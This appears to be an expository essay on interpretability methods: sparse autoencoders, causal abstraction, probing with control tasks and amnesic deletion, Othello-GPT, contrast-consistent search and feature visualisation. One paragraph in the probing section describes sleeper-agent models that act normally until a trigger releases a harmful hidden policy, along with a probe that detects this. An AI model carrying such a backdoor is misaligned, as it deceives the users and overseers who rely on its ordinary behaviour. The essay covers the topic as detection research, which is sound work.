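Sparse coding turns the preference for few active variables into a general method. It writes an activation of $M$ numbers as

$$y = \Phi z$$

where $z$ lists the strengths of $N$ features and the columns of $\Phi$ are their directions. Under superposition $N$ is larger than $M$, so there are more unknowns than equations. Sparsity can make up the difference. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, cite a result from the theory of compressed sensing that applies when we know $\Phi$ and at most $K$ features are active at once. We can then recover the strengths with high probability if $M$ is larger than some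 constant times $K \log(N/K)$. With a million features and 100 active at once, $K \log(N/K)$ is about 920. Depending on the constant, an activation of a few thousand numbers might therefore be enough.

In a trained network, $\Phi$ is unknown, so the method must learn both the directions and the strengths. Klindt and colleagues cite further theorems, including one by Hillar and Sommer, showing that sufficiently sparse features can still be recovered up to order and scale. The features must also appear in varied combinations, because variables that always fire together cannot be told apart.

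Even when there is a unique answer, finding it is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid this search by computing all the strengths in a single step, but Klindt and colleagues report a proof that this step is too simple to achieve the best possible recovery.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the shortcut also brings in assumptions about the geometry of concepts. In a ReLU SAE, or its JumpReLU variant, a latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation's numbers passes a threshold, so all the activations that switch it on lie on one side of a flat boundary. For the latent to respond to only one concept, a flat boundary must separate that concept from all the others. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ strongest latents for every input and sets the others to zero. It can draw more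 flexible boundaries, but it assumes that concepts lie at different angles from the origin and that each takes up the same number of dimensions.

Some concepts probably don't fit these descriptions. Hindupur and colleagues cite work in which the days of the week form a circle in two dimensions, while truth seems to take only one.

One test of the flat-boundary assumption used clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. No straight line could separate the clusters near the origin from the rest. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached a perfect F1 score of 1 on a cluster further out (F1 combines missed detections and false alarms), but never exceeded 0.5 on one nearer the origin. Another test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. The TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension.

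Hindupur and colleagues also built an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to an activation's distance from learned landmark points. It scored 1 on both clusters in the plane, but they had designed it for the properties they were testing, which makes the score less impressive. SpaDE also makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and they don't recommend it for every purpose. Their results show that two SAEs can disagree because of their designs, so a concept missing from one may still be in the network.

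A follow-up, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), adds that we can't judge whether an SAE has recovered a concept until we decide what kind of thing a concept is. If a concept is a set of directions, the SAE has to find directions that together span it, but if a concept is a region, the SAE has to place enough landmarks to trace the region's shape.

### Whether interventions remove the ambiguity

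Interventions give interpretability researchers evidence that a statistician with a fixed dataset doesn't have, and one might hope that this evidence would single out the correct interpretation.

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. For example, if a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", the network should continue with "Juana". One possible algorithm stores whether the giver was named first or second and uses this to choose the other name. To test this, a researcher finds the part of the activation that supposedly stores this fact, replaces it with the corresponding part from another sentence, and checks whether the network gives the name that the algorithm predicts. The share of successes is called interchange intervention accuracy.

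The fact may not be encoded in particular neurons, so the researcher first transforms the activation into new variables, makes the swap there, and transforms the result back. Most researchers allow only linear transformations, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens without the restriction.

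If the translation between a network's activations and an algorithm's values can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task provably fits any network that performs the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. No layer may lose information about the input, and every layer must have some activation that leads to each possible output. The algorithm's steps must also fit into the order of the network's layers. Because no layer loses information, each input produces a different activation, and the translation can work like a lookup table. It can match each activation to the values the algorithm would have, and swap in whatever activation gives the required output, so the fit reflects the translation far more than the network.

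Sutter and colleagues found such translations in practice. On the names task, the translations reached 100% accuracy with language models whose weights were still random. The researchers also fitted the algorithm to two small trained models that had never learned the task, though less accurately. Linear translations came close to a perfect fit only in a fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

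That pattern makes linear translations look more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally, and even linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model itself. They call the problem a dilemma because linear translations may miss information that a network stores in another format, while unrestricted ones will find almost anything.

Testing a translation on new inputs provides a partial check. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a translation on some names and tested it on others, it failed, as one would expect if it had only memorised the examples. In other experiments of theirs, translations did work on new inputs. Passing such a test is therefore good evidence against a pure lookup table, but it doesn't prove that the network uses the algorithm.

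Stricter rules don't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to enumerate its possible circuits, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then described each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent descriptions per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 places in the network where one or the other fitted perfectly under intervention.

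A neuron can have more than one description. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we count anything above 0 as "on", the neuron computes OR, and if we count only 2, it computes AND. Both are true of the neuron's activity, but they lead to different accounts of how the network gets its answer.

The problem grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues went from two to five neurons per hidden layer, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Large language models are big and do many things, so these two effects would oppose each other, and we can't tell from experiments on tiny networks which would be stronger. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers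 alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations of the same network may not matter if we only want to predict or control it, since more than one could serve equally well, but it does matter if we want to know which algorithm the network runs. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not settle which one to accept, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

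### Recovery up to a linear transformation

Some results also give grounds for optimism. Klindt and colleagues present a theorem that Reizinger and colleagues proved in 2024 about networks trained to classify. Suppose hidden variables generate the data through a nonlinear function, and a network turns the data into activations. Under the theorem's conditions, the activations are weighted sums of the hidden variables.

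This result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the network learns from class labels as well as images, and the labels serve the same purpose as the extra variable in nonlinear ICA. The result also assumes that the data come from hidden variables, that these variables form clusters matching the classes, that training finds the best possible solution, and that the activation has exactly as many dimensions as there are hidden variables.

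Klindt and colleagues offer some direct evidence that representations add up in this way. They ran images of an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together through a vision model. The activation for the combined image was close to the sum of the other two. The effect held across ten further examples and did not appear in the raw pixels. They acknowledge that simple addition can't fully explain how representations combine. "Blue triangle and red square" has the same parts as "red triangle and blue square", so a plain sum wouldn't show which colour belongs to which shape.

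Recovery up to a linear transformation also leaves the original axes unknown, as in the rotation example. Klindt and colleagues propose finding them by sparse coding. But the classification theorem requires equal numbers of features and dimensions, while superposition means there are more features than dimensions, and they list this mismatch among the open questions. Each step is supported by a theorem, but the two theorems apply under different conditions, so together they don't guarantee that the method works on a real network.

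Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so to check the result on one, Klindt and colleagues assume that true features are more interpretable than mixtures of them. A neuron that responds to elephants should make more sense to people than one that responds to elephants and balls. Unlike independence and sparsity, which are statistical assumptions, this assumption is about meaning. It is plausible for elephants, but for a feature that people have no concept of, it could lead a researcher to reject the correct axes in favour of ones that are easier to name.

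## Probing for concepts chosen in advance

Sparse coding and ICA are meant to recover a network's features before anyone has named them. A researcher who trains a probe names the concept first, which makes her assumption about meaning easy to see, but her choice of concept can still mislead her about how the network stores the information.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the tenth layer of a language model distinguishes plural nouns from singular ones.

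1. She collects sentences and labels each noun as singular or plural.
2. She runs the sentences through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and stores the tenth layer's activation at each noun.
3. She trains a small classifier on most of these examples to predict the label from the activation.
4. She measures the classifier's accuracy on the examples she held back.

The classifier is usually linear. In the general form that Barez and colleagues give, it computes

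$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, training sets $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. With only two classes, $W$ can be a single direction. Say the direction is (2, −1), $b$ is 0.3 and the activation is (0.6, 0.8). The result is 2 × 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.7. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is the usual choice of $g$ here, converts this to a probability of about 0.67 that the noun is plural.

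Test examples have to differ from the training examples enough that a probe can't score well just by memorizing. When Diera and Scherp probed for relations such as synonymy, they took 1,000 word pairs per relation from WordNet, a database of English words, and placed each pair in three neutral sentences. They made sure that no word appeared in both training and test pairs, since a probe could have scored well by remembering repeated words. The labels also depend on how the concept is defined. The probes test for synonymy as WordNet defines it, and another dictionary might label some pairs differently.

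High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The probe may also rely on something that only correlates with the concept, as a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech.

### Checking for memorisation

A probe is a trained model, so it might learn the task on its own and need little from the network beyond the identity of each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. For example, "ran" might be tagged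 as a plural noun in every sentence. These tags have no grammatical basis, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and remembering its tag.

They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. These are their results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
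|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe beats the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real task but is far better at memorising meaningless labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, but dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not help reliably.

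Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer scored 96.6% on the real tags, slightly worse than on the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes a word's identity easier to read, which would help a probe on both the real and control tasks. They leave open which layer better represents parts of speech, and the answer seems to depend on what "better" means.

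### Removing the information

A selective probe may still find information that the network ignores. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by deleting what a probe had found. If $w$ is the probe's direction, one can remove the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

In the example above, this turns (0.6, 0.8) into (0.44, 0.88), which gives a reading of zero along (2, −1). A new probe may find the same property along another direction, so they repeated the step until new probes did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well the model still performed its own task.

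The model was BERT, which predicted about 94% of words correctly before any deletion. Deleting any large part of an activation is likely to make predictions worse, so each deletion was compared with the removal of an equal number of random directions. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
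|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

BERT seems to rely on information about parts of speech and, to a lesser extent, names. Probes could also detect where phrases start fairly well (always guessing the more common label would score 59%), but deleting that information did not harm BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of deletion across the six properties they studied, though six is a small sample for detecting one.

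The result for phrases depends on whether the input includes the word BERT has to predict. It did in these tests, but in training most of the words BERT predicts are hidden. With the words hidden, accuracy started at 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases start lowered it to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. These losses are small, but random deletions lowered accuracy even less (to 57.5% and 57.3%), so BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries when it predicts hidden words.

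Even if deleting a property has no effect, this doesn't prove that the network ignores it. Barez and colleagues note that the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another route. Deletion can also leave traces of the property or remove other concepts too.

Both checks are still used. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report control tasks, use the simplest probe that will do, and follow up with a causal test such as amnesic probing. They also ask for results from all layers, not only the best one, and from several random seeds and data splits. Activation patching, another causal test, swaps activations between inputs as in the test with Juana and Kristi, but only along the probe's directions. Amnesic probing deletes information to test whether the network needs it, while patching tests whether supplying the information is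 enough to change what the network does.

### Black and white, mine and yours

All these checks test a concept that the researcher has already chosen. A sensible concept can pass them without being quite the one the network uses, as work on a network that plays the board game Othello shows.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello with a legal move. In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. The model was trained on 20 million games. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet its top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The rate was only 0.02%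 for a version trained without any games that began with a particular opening move, so the model can't have been repeating games from its training data.

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether Othello-GPT kept track of the board. For each square, they trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly. Their error rate never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% for linear probes on an untrained copy of the network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with 25.4% at best on the untrained copy. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT did represent the board, in a way that appeared "nonlinear in an essential way".

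They then tested whether the network used this representation. They adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per board on average, against 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce (0.06 errors against 2.59).

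In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network for whether a disc belonged to the current player or the opponent, rather than for its colour. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. In their comparison, linear probes for colour reached 75.0%, and nonlinear probes reached at most 98.7%.

The difference follows from simple arithmetic. If the network stores a disc as +1 along some direction when it belongs to the current player and −1 when it belongs to the opponent, a black disc reads +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. Over a whole game, black and white discs each read +1 about half the time, so no threshold along this direction separates the colours. A second direction that records whose turn it is won't help a linear probe, because the probe would have to multiply the two readings and can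 only add them. A probe with a hidden layer can combine them as needed.

The probe can still identify empty squares. On average about half the board is empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 75% of the time, which is similar to the accuracy of the linear probes for black and white.

The network did carry the information that Li and colleagues were looking for, and Nanda and colleagues say that their own results don't contradict the earlier ones. But the concept chosen first was in the wrong format. The linear probes failed because the labels were "black" and "white", and each color switches between "mine" and "yours" with every move. Black and white are what a person sees on an Othello board, so it was natural to blame the failure on a complicated code inside the network instead.

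None of the usual checks would have caught this. The comparison with an untrained network showed that the nonlinear probe had found something, and the causal test succeeded for both the original concept and the new one, with about the same result. Adding the "mine" direction to the activations flipped a disc and left 0.10 errors per board, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Both sets of probes had found the same information, so an intervention based on either could change the network's moves.

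There are other reasons to prefer "mine" and "yours". The intervention now takes a single addition instead of several rounds of adjustment. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens) that attend only to the current player's moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's. This is stronger evidence than another high accuracy because it doesn't come from a probe. In hindsight, it is also easy to see that the new concept suits the task, since the rules are the same for both colours.

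Othello-GPT seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves, and not all of them depend on the whole board. From about the middle of the game, the network often has the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes first get the whole board right. It may be using a shortcut when few squares are left. However, changing the board representation late in the game still changes the moves.

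Nanda and colleagues describe the episode as showing the danger of "projecting our preconceptions", and they don't claim that their own concept is free of them. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron for the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or, equally, a linear representation of the quantity that matters, since Newton's law uses the square. The experiments can show which quantity is easy to read, but we supplied the concept of distance ourselves.

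### Replacing labels with a demand for consistency

The rules of Othello supply labels that nobody disputes. Labeling the information a language model contains is harder. People can label statements as true or false, but their labels record what they believe, and a model might contain information that they lack. It might also output falsehoods even when it contains the information to correct them, for instance because it imitates common mistakes.

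In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find what a model knows without using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It turns each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No". The most obvious difference between the two texts' activations comes from the last word, so CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and does the same for the "No" texts.

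It then trains a linear probe to give each text a probability $p$ of being true. For each question, the training minimises

$$\left[p(x^+) - \left(1 - p(x^-)\right)\right]^2 + \min\left\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\right\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term is small only when one of the two is near 0. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that outputs 0.5 for both has a loss of 0.25.

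Across ten sets of questions and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer incorrectly by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models weren't much affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS on the same model stayed accurate, at 83.8%. This is some evidence that CCS had found information in the model that the model's answers didn't reflect.

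CCS still needs some human choices. Sharkey and colleagues note that someone must build a dataset with clear positive and negative cases. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever option gave the higher accuracy, though they describe a way to choose without labels.

The bigger assumption is that few features other than truth would satisfy the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy it perfectly. For example, a probe for the feature "contains the letter z" could give $x^+$ a probability of 1 and $x^-$ a probability of 0 when the question contains a z, and do the reverse otherwise. The two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

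They also proved a more general result about probes that give intermediate probabilities. After a small correction that makes the loss symmetric between "true" and "false", reversing any probe's answers on any set of questions, by replacing each $p$ with $1 - p$, leaves the loss exactly the same. Consistency therefore can't be the reason CCS finds the truth.

These theorems show that such probes exist, but Farquhar and colleagues note that training might not find them. To give opposite answers to the two texts of a pair, a linear probe also needs a direction that represents how the arbitrary feature combines with "Yes" or "No", and most arbitrary features probably have no such direction.

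"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" shows that contrast-consistent search (CCS) can produce probes that detect an irrelevant feature. In its experiments, each prompt asked whether a film review was positive or negative and ended with a randomly chosen word, either "Banana" or "Shed". On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, adding these words reduced accuracy at judging the reviews to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy, while others, which differed only in their random starting values, did not.

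In a more realistic test, the prompt included a person's opinion of the review, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment. They might only have detected whether the answer in the prompt matched the word Alice used, so Farquhar and colleagues don't claim to have found a representation of what Alice believes.

In another test, Alice gave no opinion on the final example, but in earlier examples she answered wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies. Two simpler methods that don't use labels still mostly gave the right answer, so this distraction was weaker.

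One of those simpler methods, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction along which the data vary most. It does not use consistency, yet its answers agreed with those of CCS more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Scott Emmons had earlier found PCA about 97% as effective as CCS. These results suggest that CCS mostly finds whichever feature is most prominent once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly describes CCS as implicitly assuming that knowledge is the second most prominent feature of the pairs.

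On ordinary prompts, that feature often does track the right answer. The critics reproduced the good results there, but they object that nothing in the method guarantees them. Removing labels moved the choice of concept into the dataset and the wording of the prompt, where it is harder to notice.

Burns had suggested elsewhere that a model might contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because a model predicting internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs would be roughly consistent. Further consistency conditions would probably exclude "Banana" but not a well-represented opinion.

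Labels would exclude many of these features, since a random word or a random opinion doesn't predict the labels. Probes trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, but they can't help where people don't know the answers. Farquhar and colleagues leave open which of the two problems is harder to solve.

### What a stated concept makes testable

The "Banana" probes met the requirements of CCS perfectly. They count as failures only because the researchers had said what the method was supposed to find and had labels to check it against. This is the best argument for choosing a concept in advance. A claim such as "a linear probe can predict the owner of each disc from layer 7" can be shown to be false, and another laboratory can repeat the test.

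Testing several stated concepts can also reveal differences between them that nobody assumed. Diera and Scherp studied a relation between words in Llama 3.1 8B in two directions, from a word to a more general one (dog to animal) and from a word to a more specific one (dog to beagle). Probes detected both, with best accuracies of 0.75 and 0.84. When the researchers removed a small set of components, the probe's evidence for the specific relation collapsed, while its evidence for the general one mostly survived. They infer that the model stores the general relation redundantly. The accuracies alone would not have shown this difference. However, the test measured only changes in the probe's output, not in the text the model generates.

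For some purposes, it only matters whether a model's activations contain the information. In a 2024 study described by Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues examined a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, sets off a harmful hidden policy. They took pairs of texts in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and used the difference between the average activations for the two answers as a direction. Measuring activations along this direction distinguished triggered from normal behaviour with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. The texts used to find the direction did not need to contain the trigger.

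The direction works well as an alarm, but that doesn't show that it means "danger". MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of activation are so far apart that many directions would separate them. The label came from the texts used to find the direction, and the alarm would work equally well with a different one.

A probe can also succeed by finding a chance pattern in its training data, which is easy because activations have so many dimensions. Sharkey and colleagues recommend testing probes on data that differ from the training examples in ways relevant to the task. They agree with Barez and colleagues that probing should supply hypotheses for causal tests, not serve as an explanation by itself.

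A failed test is often harder to learn from than this defence of probing implies. When a linear probe fails, the network may lack the information, store it in another format, or use a slightly different concept from the one the researcher chose. Li and colleagues ruled out the first possibility with their nonlinear probes and settled on the second. To test the third, someone had to think of another concept and train a probe for it, and the 20% error rate was no help in choosing which concept to try.

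## Feature visualisation and strongest examples

A researcher can start from a component, look at the inputs that activate it most strongly, and name a concept only after seeing that evidence.

### Finding or making the inputs

The simpler way to find such inputs is to search a dataset. The researcher runs every image or sentence in it through the network and sorts them by the component's activation. A person, or in more recent work a language model, then looks at the top ten or so and proposes a description. The activations determine the ranking, but the researcher chooses the dataset and how many examples to inspect.

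She can also make an input from scratch, which researchers call activation maximisation or feature visualisation. Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe a popular version for image networks. It uses gradient ascent:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and record the component's activation.
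3. Calculate the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how much a small change would raise or lower that activation.
4. Change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it.
5. Repeat, in their case 2,560 times.

The component is usually a channel. Image networks of this kind apply each small detector at every position in the image, and a channel is the set of all copies of one detector.

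Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation can separate what causes a component's activity from what only accompanies the cause. Suppose a component's strongest examples all show anglers holding fish. We can't tell from these photographs whether it responds to the fish or to the fingers. Optimisation starts from an image that contains neither, so if fingers appear in the result, they probably raised the activation.

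### What the regulariser assumes

In practice, these five steps produce noise and fine repeating patterns, which activate the component strongly but in which a person can see nothing. Olah and colleagues think the patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, images that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. To get legible pictures, researchers subtract a penalty called a regulariser:

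$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\right]$$

Here $a(x)$ is the component's activation for the image $x$, the penalty $R(x)$ is large for images the researcher wants to avoid, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. A common choice for $R$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels.

Suppose a noisy image has an activation of 10 and a penalty of 8, while a smooth picture of a dog has an activation of 6 and a penalty of 1. Without the regulariser, the noise scores higher, by 10 to 6. With $\lambda = 1$, the dog scores higher, by 5 to 2, although the component still responds more strongly to the noise. The ranking changes because the researcher penalised abrupt changes between pixels, which she did because photographs contain fewer of them than noise does.

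She also has to choose $\lambda$ by judging how the pictures look, because nothing in the network determines a correct value. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new regularisers because earlier versions of the method produced "less recognizable images". An optimised image therefore shows what activates the component among images that people can recognise.

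Other regularisers make different assumptions. One method shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at each step, so only patterns that survive these changes build up. Another trains a second network to generate realistic images and searches only among its outputs. This gives the most lifelike results, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts of an image came from the network under study. For example, the generator could add a dog's nose even if the component responds only to fur.

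Restricting the search to natural-looking images makes sense if we want to know how a network handles photographs. It also assumes less than a probe does, since the researcher specifies what images look like but not which concept the component represents. However, the restriction can hide some of what a component responds to. Olah and colleagues note that penalising fine detail also discourages genuine edges.

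A single optimised image can be misleading even when it is legible. For one neuron, the image had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images together, with an added term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, so they changed their description to fur texture. The strongest dataset examples were broadly consistent with this description, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. However, rewarding differences can also introduce irrelevant details into the images.

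### High-low frequency detectors

These methods can find features that nobody thought to probe for. While cataloguing the early layers of Inception v1, researchers found fifteen neurons that respond to fine detail (high spatial frequency) on one side and smoothness (low spatial frequency) on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes this as a feature the researchers would not have expected to find.

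The optimised images all showed fine detail beside a smooth area, even when the researchers rewarded differences between the images. The strongest photographs often had a detailed object against a blurred background, such as a microphone's latticework or the feathers on a hummingbird's head. But some showed the brushed metal of a music player beside its shiny screen, so the neurons don't simply detect the edges of objects.

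The researchers then varied the angle of artificial patterns and the difference in frequency between their two sides. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered the full circle. The researchers explained these responses using the network's weights. Most of the strongest connections to these neurons come from two groups of earlier neurons, one responding to fine textures and the other to smooth ones. In each detector, one group raises the activation on one side and lowers it on the other, and the second group does the reverse.

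Three other image networks have similar neurons, between 29% and 33% of the way through their layers. In Inception v1, eight of the twenty next-layer neurons most strongly connected to these detectors help detect boundaries. This makes sense, since a change from sharp to blurred often marks the edge of an object.

The weights are the best part of this evidence because they don't depend on anyone's impression of a picture. Interpreting the pictures alone involves some choices. In the optimised images, the detailed side was green and magenta, but the name "high-low frequency detector" doesn't mention colour. The article suggests that the earlier fine-texture neurons also respond slightly to those colours. Treating colour as incidental seems right, but the researchers chose to do so without testing it in the artificial patterns, which varied only in angle and frequency. The choice of regulariser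 also mattered, because a strong enough penalty on fine detail could have erased half of the pattern.

The feature was unexpected, but people already had the concepts to describe it. Spatial frequency is a standard term, and photographers call the look of an out-of-focus background bokeh.

### Matching units to a list of concepts

Network Dissection (Bau and colleagues, 2017) starts from a fixed list of concepts. It uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked the pixels that show each concept. The method compares the regions where a unit (here, a channel) is active with the marked regions, and counts the unit as a detector for a concept if the two match well enough. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bau and colleagues scored every convolutional unit in four networks this way, then ranked the networks by how many units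 matched a concept.

Applying the same test to every unit allowed Bau and colleagues to compare neurons with random directions, and they found that neurons were interpretable more often. Olah and colleagues had the same impression from their own work, but Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found random directions just as meaningful.

Colin and colleagues object that the method can only find concepts in Broden's vocabulary, and that matching a listed concept is not the same as being understandable. A high-low frequency detector would probably score badly unless the list included that transition. Neurons score better than random directions, but this could mean either that they are more meaningful or only that they match this vocabulary more often.

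### Predicting activations from pictures

We can test whether examples show what a component responds to, without a list of concepts, by asking people who have studied them to predict its response to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tried this with ten participants and channels from Inception v1. In each trial, the participant saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it very little. These were either photographs or images optimised by Olah and colleagues' method. The participant then predicted which of two new photographs would activate the channel strongly.

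Participants answered correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 participants, accuracy was 72% with optimised images and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weak ones, accuracy fell to about 64% with an optimised image and 73% with a photograph. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels that researchers had picked as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones.

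Photographs might seem to have an unfair advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want explanations of how networks respond to natural inputs. This reply is fair for that purpose, and it weakens the claim that optimised images show more precisely what a component responds to.

The task also doesn't require anyone to describe the feature. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and couldn't say how they had done it. The task is therefore a good test of whether the pictures carry information, but success is only weak evidence that anyone understands the feature. It was also deliberately easy, since the two photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range. Someone could do well without knowing how the channel responds to ordinary images in between.

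### One neuron in three datasets

Photographs did better in that comparison, but the strongest examples in a dataset depend on what the dataset contains. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) compared the strongest examples for neuron 221 in BERT's last layer across several datasets. Among questions from Quora, the strongest examples were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they showed characters taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each list suggests a clear meaning, which a researcher who saw only that list would have no reason to doubt.

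They then tested how common this was, using 624,712 sentences from four datasets. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern, without knowing whether the sentences were the strongest examples for a neuron, the strongest for a random direction, or a random selection. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of the random selections. Across the four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

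Since random directions produced patterns just as often, finding a pattern in a neuron's strongest examples is little evidence that the neuron represents it. Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations for their results. BERT gives similar activations to sentences with similar meanings, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often close together and share a topic. The datasets also occupy different regions of the activation space, so the sentences furthest along the same direction have a different topic in each dataset. Finally, some annotators see patterns more readily than others. One found an average of 1.6 patterns per direction, while another found 0.56.

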